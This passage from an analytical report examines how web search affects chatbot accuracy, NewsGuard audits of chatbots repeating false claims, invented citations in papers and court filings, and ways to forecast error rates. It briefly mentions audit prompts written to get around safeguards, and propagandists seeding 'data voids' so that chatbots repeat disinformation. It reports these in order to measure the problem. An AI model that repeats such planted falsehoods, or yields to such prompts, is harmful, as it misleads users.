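| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 91% |

Errors fell by more than 60% for all four, without any change to the model that wrote the answer. Some of that drop comes from searching every time. Kale also chose questions that a standard search would answer in its first one or two results, which suits a system that reads only two. A question about an obscure court ruling would suit it much less.

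### The same models with search on and off

Kale tested each model with and without search on 783 questions about older facts, which the models could have learned in training. Search still helped, and it helped the smaller models most. GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose from 52% to 85%, while GPT-5's rose from 76% to 91%. Where GPT-5 mini chose to search, it corrected 246 answers that it had got wrong from memory, but got 26 wrong that it had answered correctly from memory.

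Retrieval helps even more when models can't answer from stored knowledge. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested models on such questions. Without search, they got between 19% and 39% right, largely because they often abstained. With search, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast both reached 83%, but Mistral Small and Claude 3.5 Haiku gained little or nothing, so the benefit depends on how well a model uses search.

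*WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used a more ordinary sample, drawn from questions people asked chatbots between 2023 and 2025. Fact-checking software scored the answers to the factual questions from 0 to 1.

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.890 | 0.896 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.878 | 0.852 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.867 | 0.916 |

Only Gemini, a small model, improved significantly with search, though Ceron and colleagues had expected all three models to improve. One likely reason the other two didn't is that models already know the answers to most everyday questions. False alarms by the fact-checker may also have hidden a gain.

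In specialist fields, the results depend on the task. *PanCanBench* (2026), a test on pancreatic cancer, found that search did not significantly help GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sometimes search made an answer less complete. One model correctly described the phases of clinical trials without search but left them out when it had search results.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) tested models on the rules for shipping hazardous cargo. On a task that mostly involved looking things up, search raised GPT-5.4 Mini's score from 32% to 82%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's only from 64% to 69%. On another task, Sonnet's score fell from 58% to 51% with search. A large model may already contain some of the knowledge that a company pays a search service to provide.

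### Are newer models better at searching?

FACTS Search, the part of the FACTS suite that requires a search tool, has 1,884 questions. To answer one of them, a model has to identify three boxers who competed at the 1960 Olympics, find their birth years and add them up. Small failures add up on questions like this. If a model had a 90% chance of finding each birth year, it would find all three only 73% of the time.

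Cheng and colleagues gave every model the same search engine, Brave, so differences between commercial search services can't affect the scores. They published the share of questions that models answered correctly and the share they declined to answer. Subtracting both from 100% gives the share of wrong answers.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 64.6% | 31.7% | 3.7% |
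| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 13.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 62.4% | 24.6% | 13.0% |
| o4-mini | 66.2% | 26.6% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 67.9% | 9.6% | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 65.0% | 8.1% | 26.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.2% | 9.9% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.9% | 23.5% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8% | 11.8% | 4.4% |

Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports that the error rate fell by 55% from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, if questions the model declined to answer are counted as errors. Wrong answers alone fell by half.

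Some of the other models changed in ways that accuracy alone doesn't capture. GPT-5 mini was barely more accurate than o4-mini, but it gave only about a third as many wrong answers because it declined to answer far more often. Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, answered more questions than Opus 4.1 and got more right. It also gave slightly more wrong answers, though that increase could be due to chance.

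The Gemini comparison also shows why a reading test can't replace a search test. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than its predecessor with a supplied document, but 20 points better when it had to search. Its advantage didn't come from searching more, since it averaged 3.4 searches per question, compared with 4.3 for GPT-5.

The improvement may be somewhat inflated, because Cheng and colleagues used older Gemini models to filter the questions. They removed any that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search, and for some sets they also removed questions that a Gemini model could answer with search. Such filtering can lower the scores of models similar to the one used for filtering. The test also grades short answers against a reference answer and doesn't check whether a cited page supports them.

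### When the search finds half an answer

A search often returns a source that is relevant but doesn't fully answer the question. For the question about nurses, it might find a news story that says Pruett and Dunne tested the glasses on 212 nurses but doesn't give the result. The model then has the names and the number, and could easily make up a plausible finding.

*Sufficient Context* (2024) separated cases where the retrieved text held enough to answer the question from cases where it didn't. When the text was sufficient, models were correct more often, though they still usually gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. When it was insufficient, they abstained more but also gave more wrong answers, even though "I don't know" would often have been the better response. The smallest model, Gemma 27B, had particular trouble.

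Developers could make the models abstain whenever the retrieved text is insufficient, but this would also block the correct answers the models gave to a large share of those questions, presumably with the help of memory. Whether to do so depends on whether users want a likely answer or one they can trace.

In legal research, a search can return a passage that matches the question closely but comes from another jurisdiction, or from a decision that a higher court has since overturned. The *Hallucination-Free?* audit tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that searched the publishers' own legal databases. They hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of queries, less often than GPT-4 did without retrieval. HalluHard counts errors differently, but its failure rate of about a third on legal questions, even with web search, gives little sign that the problem has gone away.

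Developers can also enlarge the collection the system searches. In 2024, Rulin Shao and colleagues built a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens and found that performance on knowledge-heavy questions kept improving as the collection grew. A small model with a large collection could beat a larger model without one. But a larger collection also contains more unreliable pages. Chatbots that search the open web already have an enormous collection, so their harder task is often choosing among the pages.

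### When the page is wrong

A model that accurately repeats a false page is faithful to its source but still misleads the reader. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, has tested chatbots on this since 2024. Each audit uses ten false claims circulating in the news. NewsGuard puts each claim to the chatbots in three ways: a neutral question, a question that assumes the claim is true, and a "malicious" prompt written to get around safeguards (Euronews, 2025).

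*AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (NewsGuard, 2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, refusals fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard blames live web search, which let chatbots answer questions about recent events but also led them to treat unreliable sites as credible.

The fall in refusals could explain the whole increase in false answers. Out of every 100 prompts, chatbots refused 31 fewer, repeated the falsehood in 17 more and debunked it in 14 more (65, up from 51). The increase would be this large if their error rate stayed the same on the kinds of prompt they already answered and they got just over half of the newly answered ones wrong. So the audit doesn't show that chatbots became worse at judging sources, but answering everything did make them worse for anyone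 who would have preferred no answer to a false one.

#### How much do the monthly figures vary?

Other rounds of the audit make the doubling look less certain. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) reports 94 false answers, 38 refusals and 198 debunks out of 330 for June 2025. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) covers July.

| Month | False claim repeated | No answer | Debunked |
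|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The false-claim rate rose by 15 points between July and August 2025, nearly as much as it rose over the whole year. The technology can't have changed that much in a month. The likelier cause is that each round uses only ten claims, some much harder to check than others. Chatbots will tend to get the same hard claims wrong, so 300 answers provide much less information than answers to 300 independent questions would.

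For January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of "more than 28%" across 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2. This is lower than the August 2025 rate but higher than the July 2025 rate, so it is consistent with either improvement or no change. NewsGuard ran another round in May 2026 but left the result out of its public summary.

Rates for individual chatbots are even less reliable, because each one answers only 30 prompts. The Decoder reports false-answer rates of 10% for Claude and 16.67% for Gemini in August 2025, which amount to three and five answers. Perplexity's change is harder to attribute to chance, because it debunked every claim in August 2024 and repeated almost half of them a year later.

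#### Manipulation or a shortage of good pages?

The audits also don't estimate how often ordinary users encounter false claims, since two thirds of the prompts are leading or malicious. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study, makes a similar objection to another NewsGuard report, from March 2025, which found that chatbots repeated claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, in 33% of answers. The study criticises the report for using obscure prompts, not publishing the full set, and not distinguishing answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation.

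Its researchers ran their own test in April 2025, collecting 416 answers from four chatbots using 13 prompts. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 linked to the Pravda network, almost always in reply to very specific claims that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. The researchers mainly blame "data voids", topics with so few reliable pages that bad ones dominate the results. Propagandists can exploit these voids or create them, so the distinction between data voids and deliberate manipulation matters less than it may seem. Lawfare describes how a false story can spread across enough fringe sites that AI systems start to repeat it.

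Later evidence partly supports the idea of data voids. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes research by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected 93% of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had covered, and 76% of those that none had. But publishing a correction doesn't always fix the models' answers. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got false answers from several models both before and after it wrote about the claims. The correction may have ranked too low in search results, or the model may not have searched.

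#### Compared with an ordinary search

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested what people would have found without a chatbot, which none of these audits did. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, wrote a neutral and a leading question about each, and put the questions to six chatbots with web access and four search engines.

The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. According to Abu-Fadel, they did not challenge the story at all in 12 of 180 answers (7%). NPR counted a search engine's first page of results as a failure if the only relevant links repeated the falsehood, and 18 of 120 pages (15%) failed. The AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links did. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context.

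This test was more lenient than NewsGuard's audits and included no malicious prompts, so the results don't show that chatbots improved between January and July. The chatbots did better than the search engines, even though the scoring, if anything, favoured the search engines. A page of results passed if it had one relevant link that didn't repeat the falsehood, and a hurried reader might not click on that link.

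### Agents that search again and check their work

If a search misses 20% of the time and failures are independent, a second search would raise the chance of finding the right text from 80% to 96%. The total error in the earlier example would then fall from 10.4% to 4.5%. But failures often aren't independent, because a model that misinterpreted the question the first time will probably do so again.

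In Kale's test on recent facts, GPT-5 mini was right 84% of the time when it searched once and 68% when it searched twice. Models search again mainly when the first attempt has gone badly, so the second search probably didn't cause the drop. But the lower figure does suggest that a second search often isn't enough to answer a hard question correctly.

Current agents search much more than that. *LongSearchEval* (2026) gave several models long research tasks, on which they averaged between 9 and 22 searches. The amount of text they read varied tenfold. GPT-6.1-Sol had the best score, 68.8 out of 100, but its lead over GPT-6-Luna-Pro could easily be due to chance. Grok 4.20 returned the most links, about 14 per task, but didn't have the best answers, so a long list of sources is poor evidence that an agent has done the research well.

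Kale puts search fees at about one cent per question, not counting the cost of processing the pages. In the dangerous-goods test, turning search on multiplied GPT-5.4 Mini's total cost by 45 and raised its score on the lookup task by 50 points. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it multiplied the cost by 538 and raised the score by less than 6 points.

An agent can also check each claim in its draft against the source. Suppose it produces 1,000 answers with the original error rate of 10.4%, and its check rejects 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. Wrong answers fall from 104 to 21, and the error rate among the remaining answers is 2.4%, but the check also withholds 45 correct answers from the user.

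That example assumes the check can detect the error. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) found that web search helped five Qwen3 models detect and correct hallucinations. The stronger models gained little, while the weaker ones gained more but could still do worse than the best models without search. The check also uses the same search engine, so it may retrieve the same poor pages.

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look again at the evidence and sources usually gets a better answer. This is one expert's experience rather than a measured effect, but asking again takes little effort.

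A citation check is weakest when the source is false. In NPR's test, Meta AI repeated a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, and credited it to the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine never ran the story, which came from a video impersonating *Le Point* that pro-Russian websites then spread. Checking the claim against one of those websites would probably have found it there, attributed to the magazine.

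## Why do invented citations keep rising in journals and courts?

Invented references became more common in published papers until at least early 2026, even though the best models now rarely produce them when asked for an ordinary literature review. The number of fakes in print also depends on how many people write with AI and how carefully they check the result. Journals also publish papers months after they are written, so the latest audits mostly reflect models from 2025 or earlier. In court cases, fake citations may have started to fall during 2026, but the recent counts are incomplete.

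### How many published references are invented?

In the largest audit, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to August 2025. A real work can be missing from a catalogue because its journal is obscure, or because software mistook the journal's name for the title. Zhao and colleagues therefore searched in stages:

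1. They looked up each title in two large research catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and allowed small differences in wording. This matched 95.1% of the references.
2. They used GPT-4o-mini to set aside news stories, reports and other non-academic documents, and to extract the remaining titles again. A second search left 1.54% unmatched.
3. They looked for the rest on Google Scholar. They accepted a work if it had its own entry or at least three mentions elsewhere.

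Zhao and colleagues counted only the monthly increase in unmatched references over November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, because some real works still had no match. If 0.3% of references had no match then and 0.7% had none in a later month, they would estimate that 0.4% of the later month's references were invented.

This works only if ordinary errors stayed about as common as before. To check, students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each collection. Zhao, Wang and colleagues report in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* that the share the students judged fake agreed with the estimates.

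| Collection | Main subjects | Invented references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (preprints) | Physics, mathematics, computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (preprints) | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (preprints) | Social science, law | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (journals) | Medicine, biology | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that these four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The estimate is imprecise because they checked only a tenth of the PubMed Central papers, and because their data ended in August and they projected the remaining months by assuming exponential growth. Their matching rules were lenient, though, so they think the true number is probably higher.

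#### Who cites them?

Rates of unmatched references were highest in social science and computer science, and in papers whose wording suggested AI assistance. Small teams and less experienced authors also had more of them. Last authors on affected papers, often the senior ones, had previously published 27% to 73% fewer papers than last authors on similar papers without unmatched references, depending on the collection.

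Most affected papers contain only a few fakes. On arXiv, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to 10%) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. The increase seems to come more from many authors letting one or two fakes through than from a few submitting wholly invented bibliographies. Prestigious journals are only partly protected. The top tenth of biomedical journals by citation impact had clearly fewer fakes and the bottom tenth clearly more, but there was no consistent pattern in between.

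### The twelvefold rise in biomedical papers

A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the share of papers with fabricated references, and CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) gives the number of fake references per paper.

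| Period | Papers with at least one fake | Fakes per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (end of year) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

The "more than twelvefold" rise in the headlines is the increase from 4 to 51.3 fake references per 10,000 papers. In all, Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fakes in 2,810 papers, or one in every 24,000 references they checked.

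Topaz's team found a far lower rate of invented references than Zhao and colleagues estimated. The papers Topaz's team audited had about 39 checked references each, so 51.3 fakes per 10,000 papers is about 0.013% of references, a twentieth of Zhao's 0.27%. The gap is most likely due to which references Topaz's team checked. HealthDay (2026) reports that the team kept only those with a PubMed identifier and excluded the other 23%. PubMed gives identifiers to real works, so an invented reference will usually have none, unless it carries another paper's identifier. The audit is therefore better evidence of the trend in invented references than of their total number.

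Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two fake references, but a few had many more. In one 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 60% of the 30 references checked were fake. CIDRAP also describes two researchers who coauthored 11 papers with a total of 15 fake references in one surgical journal, which suggests a paper mill (a business that sells low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts). Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers the team flagged had not been corrected.

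Conference papers show a similar rise. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with an invented reference at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them from the most recent event. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

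Counts this small depend on careful checking. *Testing Our Foundations* began with 464 suspicious references across all its venues and confirmed only 30. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* reported a problem rate of 17% in AI survey papers, mostly because of faulty extraction. A re-audit using the papers' source files put the fabrication rate at about 0.14%.

### How many court cases are there?

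Damien Charlotin's public database had 2,334 court decisions in late November 2026, up from 116 in May 2025.

| Date | Decisions in the database | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | |
| 8 June 2025 | 149 | 2.4 |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

The first two totals come from the blogger Simon Willison (2025) and eDiscovery Today (2025), and the third from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The May 2026 total is from Charlotin's own page, and the October total is from Vaquill (2026), a legal technology vendor. The latest is from Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

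Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone relied on material an AI had made up. He generally leaves out mere allegations but includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. The database also covers false quotations and misrepresented cases, so 2,334 isn't a count of filings with nonexistent cases. The total also excludes fakes that nobody noticed, or that a judge noticed but didn't write about.

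Some of the growth comes from better coverage. Charlotin started the database in April 2025 and has since used referrals, targeted searches and software to add many older decisions. Robert says his coverage is strongest in the United States, where court records are easier to get. About two thirds of the October total was American.

A Canadian count also rose, as Charlotin's did early on. Law360 Canada (2026) reports 7 decisions that flagged fictitious citations in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026. In 82 of these 111 decisions, the court found or presumed that AI was responsible.

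### How can better models lead to more fakes?

The number of fakes that get through is the product of three factors:

incidents = documents written with AI × fabrication rate × share not caught

The fabrication rate here is the number of fakes per document, not per reference.

Suppose models improve tenfold, use rises eightfold, and people miss twice as large a share of the fakes.

| | Before | After | Change |
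|---|---|---|---|
| Documents written with AI | 10,000 | 80,000 | × 8 |
| Fakes per document | 1 | 0.1 | ÷ 10 |
| Share not caught | 20% | 40% | × 2 |
| Fakes that get through | 2,000 | 3,200 | × 1.6 |

Incidents rise by 60%, even though each document is ten times less likely to contain a fake citation before anyone checks it. If people had still missed only 20% of the fakes, incidents would have fallen by 20%, to 1,600.

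People may well check references less as models improve. An author who finds that half of a chatbot's references are fake will probably look up all the others, but one who finds ten good references in a row may stop looking. This is a guess that the audits don't test, but they do show that later checks miss most fakes. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who don't routinely check reference lists. When bioRxiv preprints were later published in journals, 85.3% of their invented references were still there.

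AI use has certainly grown, though it is hard to say by how much. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that signs of AI drafting were nearly absent in 2022 but appeared in more than a third of the complaints examined in Santa Clara County, California, in 2026. But one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 complaints, depending on its settings.

The twelvefold rise is also less surprising because it started from a low level. Many papers published in 2023 were written before ChatGPT existed or soon after, so hardly any could contain citations it had invented. Invented citations could multiply from that level even while the models improved every year.

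For court cases, the formula needs a fourth factor, the chance that the court catches the fake, because Charlotin can count only fakes that lawyers miss and courts catch. More vigilant judges would raise his count even if filings contained no more fakes.

### What else could explain the rise?

#### Publication lag

Biomedical papers are typically published 100 to 200 days after submission, according to CIDRAP. The papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 would therefore mostly have been submitted between mid-June and mid-November 2025, before the models of 2026 were available.

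Publication delays can't explain the whole increase, because arXiv usually posts papers within days and invented references there also increased fastest from mid-2024. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI research assistants, which compile citations automatically, may have contributed to this.

Courts have delays too. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge sanctioned two lawyers over a brief filed the year before.

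#### Free and older models

Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, found that people without lawyers account for most of the American cases in Charlotin's database. In a passage Willison quotes, Pfefferkorn says it is no wonder these litigants depend on free or cheap AI tools. Those tools don't always improve with each release. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* compared eight generations of free ChatGPT models on legal drafting. Early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but performance slipped with GPT-5.1, which invented 6.57% of its citations. Newer models also cited more cases per document.

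This is a good explanation for courts. It is weaker for journals, where the audits don't record which model an author used.

#### Drafts rewritten without search

An author might find real sources with a search tool, then ask a chatbot without search to shorten the draft or reformat its references. The chatbot might then change a title or add a work that doesn't exist. This could explain why many papers contain only one or two fakes, but incomplete checking would explain it equally well. Comparing drafts of each paper would show when the fakes appeared.

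#### Copying earlier fakes

Once a paper with an invented reference is online, Google Scholar may list the nonexistent work as a citation, and other authors may copy it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries. But copying probably explains little of the increase they measured, because they treated any work with at least three mentions as real, which would exclude widely copied fakes from their count.

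Fake cases also appear in legal databases, because a judge who condemns one often has to name it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how research databases present these fake authorities in published decisions. A careless reader, or a program that extracts case names, could mistake one for a real precedent.

#### Better detection

Better detection can't explain much of the rise in journals, because each audit applied the same method to papers from every year. It probably explains some of the rise in courts, because judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for fakes and Charlotin has a larger network of people who send him cases.

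### Do the 2026 data show a turn?

If better models were starting to outweigh the growth in use, the number of fakes per AI-assisted document would fall first, though the total could keep rising for a while. Preprints should improve before journals, by roughly three to seven months if the delay CIDRAP gives is typical. To see this, researchers would need to sort papers by month of submission, not publication, and court filings by filing date.

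The published audits stop too early to show such a turn. Zhao and colleagues saw no sign of levelling off, but their data end in August 2025. In Topaz's audit, the number of fake citations per 10,000 papers rose by only 11% between the end of 2025 and the first seven weeks of 2026. That may be the start of a slowdown, but over such a short period, a handful of papers with many fakes could shift the result.

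In more recent evidence from courts, Robert reports that Charlotin's count fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools.

Late additions could erase much of that fall. The database now lists 1,390 cases from 2026 and 944 from earlier years, but it had only 712 cases at the end of December 2025, so Charlotin must have found about 230 older decisions since then. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 2025, when the count for May rose from 20 on the 25th to 39 two weeks later. If the count for the third quarter of 2026 is only 80% complete and the first quarter's is complete, the third quarter's true total is 470, slightly more than the first quarter's 462.

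The database has grown more slowly since October, which is some evidence that the fall is real, because the growth rate includes every decision added, regardless of date. But this evidence covers only six weeks, and the growth rate also depends on how much time Charlotin spent looking.

British cases don't show a decline yet. The barrister Matthew Lee counted 76 confirmed or suspected cases in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026), published on 3 September, and 100 in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), published eight weeks later.

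Even a confirmed fall in court cases with invented citations wouldn't prove that better models caused it. Lawyers may be checking more because they fear sanctions, and judges may be writing about fewer of the fakes they find. The errors may also be getting harder to notice. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a US appeals court's remark in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law. Charlotin's database includes such errors only if someone catches them, which takes more work than finding that a case doesn't exist.

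## Which forecasting methods suit this capability?

A model's accuracy with a search engine is easier to forecast than its faithfulness to a supplied document. Search scores tend to rise with a model's general ability, while document scores are only weakly related to it and have risen and fallen sharply from one release to the next. Most kinds of citation error have too few comparable measurements to fit a reliable trend, so forecasters do better with a simple baseline, or with separate estimates of how often a model finds the right text, how often it misreads that text and how often it guesses.

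### Extending a trend

The most familiar method is to plot error rates by release date, fit a line and extend it. This assumes that whatever drove past improvement will continue at the same pace.

Forecasting error rates with a straight line in percentage points soon gives impossible results. On FACTS Search, the error rate, counting declined questions as errors, fell from 36.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 16.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. The research organisation Epoch AI lists the two models' release dates as 154 days apart. At that pace, the error rate would reach zero after another 125 days, in March 2026, and then turn negative.

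Forecasters therefore usually fit the log-odds of an error:

log-odds = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the error rate, so *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) is the number of wrong answers for each right one. A straight line in log-odds always converts back to a rate between 0% and 100%. Log-odds also treat proportional improvements more evenly. In percentage points, a fall from 40% to 20% is 20 times as large as a fall from 2% to 1%, but in log-odds it is only 1.4 times as large. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Owen found this kind of curve the most accurate for predicting benchmark scores from a model's scale.

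#### The two Gemini models

Cheng and colleagues tested both Gemini models on search and on documents. The last row of the table extends each line to November 2026, a year after Gemini 3 Pro's release.

| | FACTS Search | FACTS Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.1% | 25.8% |
| Errors, Gemini 3 Pro | 16.2% | 31.0% |
| Error ratio | 0.45 | 1.20 |
| Log-odds, Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.57 | −1.06 |
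| Log-odds, Gemini 3 Pro | −1.64 | −0.80 |
| Change over 154 days | −1.07 | +0.26 |
| Forecast errors, November 2026 | 1.5% | 45% |

On search, the odds of an error halved about every 100 days (154 × 0.693 ÷ 1.07). The error rate halved more slowly, about every 133 days, but the two measures converge as errors become rare.

The 100-day figure is less certain than the published margins of error for the two scores imply. Those margins would put it between about 88 and 115 days, but they reflect only the choice of questions, not how much one release differs from the next. A line fits any two points exactly, so these two scores can't be used to estimate how far a third model's score might fall from it.

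The same calculation gives very different results for other companies on FACTS Search. The odds of an error halved about every 200 days between Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, but doubled about every 92 days between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The Grounding column shows that a forecast from one test can't be applied to another either, since the same two Gemini models lead to a forecast of near-perfect performance on one test and near-collapse on the other.

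A trend is more useful when it includes five or six releases from one company on the same version of a test, but few faithfulness tests have that many. Vectara, for example, had to start a new series when it replaced its articles in 2025. Published studies are also a slow source of new data points. *When Technology Outruns Science* found that, among 2026 publications testing a model with an identifiable successor, 97% came out after the successor did. Preprints are a better source for a trend because they tested models that were, on average, 109 days newer than those in papers submitted to journals.

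#### Errors that can't go away

Some test questions are faulty, and even a good model can keep failing them. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, a third person answered 1,000 of the test's questions and disagreed with the official answer on 5.6%. OpenAI traced half of those disagreements to mistakes by that person or the grader, and half to faults in the questions, such as ambiguity. It therefore estimates that about 3% of the test is faulty.

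A forecaster can allow for this with a floor term, *f*, the share of faulty questions:

observed error = *f* + (1 − *f*) × real error

This version assumes that models always fail the faulty questions. If *f* is 3% and a company halves its real error rate from 7.2% to 3.6%, the observed rate falls only from 10% to 6.5%. A trend line without the floor would then forecast 4.2% for the next release and 2.7% for the one after, which is below the 3% floor.

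The error floor set by faulty questions makes little difference while errors are common. If 3% of the FACTS Search questions were faulty, the odds of a real error would have halved every 90 days instead of every 100. But the error rate forecast for November 2026 would rise from 1.5% to 3.9%, because by then most of the remaining errors would come from the faulty questions.

On FACTS Grounding, the larger problem is false alarms by the judges. Cheng and colleagues tried out their judges on 320 answers that people had already labelled. Their published precision and recall figures imply these rates:

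| Judge | Bad answers caught | Good answers wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 27% |

The leaderboard averages the two judges' scores. If they made mistakes at the same rates there, they would wrongly fail a flawless model on 22% of the tasks, and it would score 78%. GPT-5.2 already scores 76.2%. False alarms could therefore matter much more on this test than its high failure rates suggest.

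The true ceiling is uncertain, because only about 250 of the labelled answers were good and those may have been harder to judge than usual. But a forecast that some model will score 90% on this test is partly a forecast that the judges will make fewer mistakes when grading it.

### Predicting from general capability

Forecasters can also predict a model's general ability first, then convert that into a score for faithfulness. Traditional scaling laws start from the computing power used in training, which companies rarely disclose. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) starts from a model's scores on ordinary benchmarks instead.

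1. They collected scores for 77 models from 21 families on tests of subjects such as general knowledge, mathematics and programming.
2. They looked for a few underlying abilities that explained most of the differences between models. One general factor accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three factors together for about 97%.
3. They fitted a curve from those three factors to the score they wanted to predict.

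The curve is

error ≈ *h* × σ(β·*S* + α)

where *S* holds the model's three ability scores, β and α are fitted numbers, and σ is the S-shaped function from the formula for recalling references. The number *h* limits how high errors can go, since even a weak model may get some answers right. A test with faulty questions would need a similar limit at the low end.

Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting curves to 47 weaker models and predicting the results of 30 stronger ones left out of the fit. These predictions were more accurate than those based on computing power. They also predicted GPT-4's scores on two tests of AI agents from the scores of weaker models. In May 2024 they published forecasts for future models, which predicted the results of models released by September well, including one with 405 billion parameters.

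The method assumes that two equally able models will do about equally well on the new task, whichever company made them. Ruan and colleagues used no benchmark that tests whether an answer keeps to a supplied document, so this assumption is worth checking before relying on it.

#### Does faithfulness follow general ability?

Epoch AI publishes a combined measure of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Thirteen of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested also have a score on this index. These six show the pattern:

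| Model | Epoch index | FACTS Search | FACTS Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 137.5 | 64.6% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 140.3 | 60.0% | 69.9% |
| o3 | 147.1 | 74.8% | 36.2% |
| Grok 4 | 147.1 | 75.3% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 77.7% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.4 | 83.8% | 69.0% |

Grok 4 and o3 have the same score on the index and nearly the same on search, but their scores on documents differ by more than 18 points.

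A rank correlation measures how similarly two lists order the same models, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Across all 13 models, the Epoch index has a rank correlation of 0.66 with FACTS Search but only 0.10 with FACTS Grounding. Leaving out GPT-5.1, which did unusually badly on the whole suite, raises the first figure to 0.89 but the second only to 0.15.

The measured correlation is 0.10, but with so few models the true one could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. Noisy judging may also make the measured correlation weaker than the true one. Even so, learning that a model is much more capable should change a forecast of its document score very little, though it is a good reason to expect better search results.

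The company that made a model seems to be a better guide to its document score. The three Gemini models in the group and GPT-5 were the only ones to score 69% or more. Among Anthropic's three models, the document score rose with the index. A forecaster could therefore fit a separate starting level for each company, but that would use up most of the information in 13 data points.

### Forecasting the components

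An error rate can stay flat while two of its components change in opposite directions. In a component forecast, the forecaster predicts each component separately, then combines the predictions. For a product with search, the forecaster can use the error formula from the section on retrieval.

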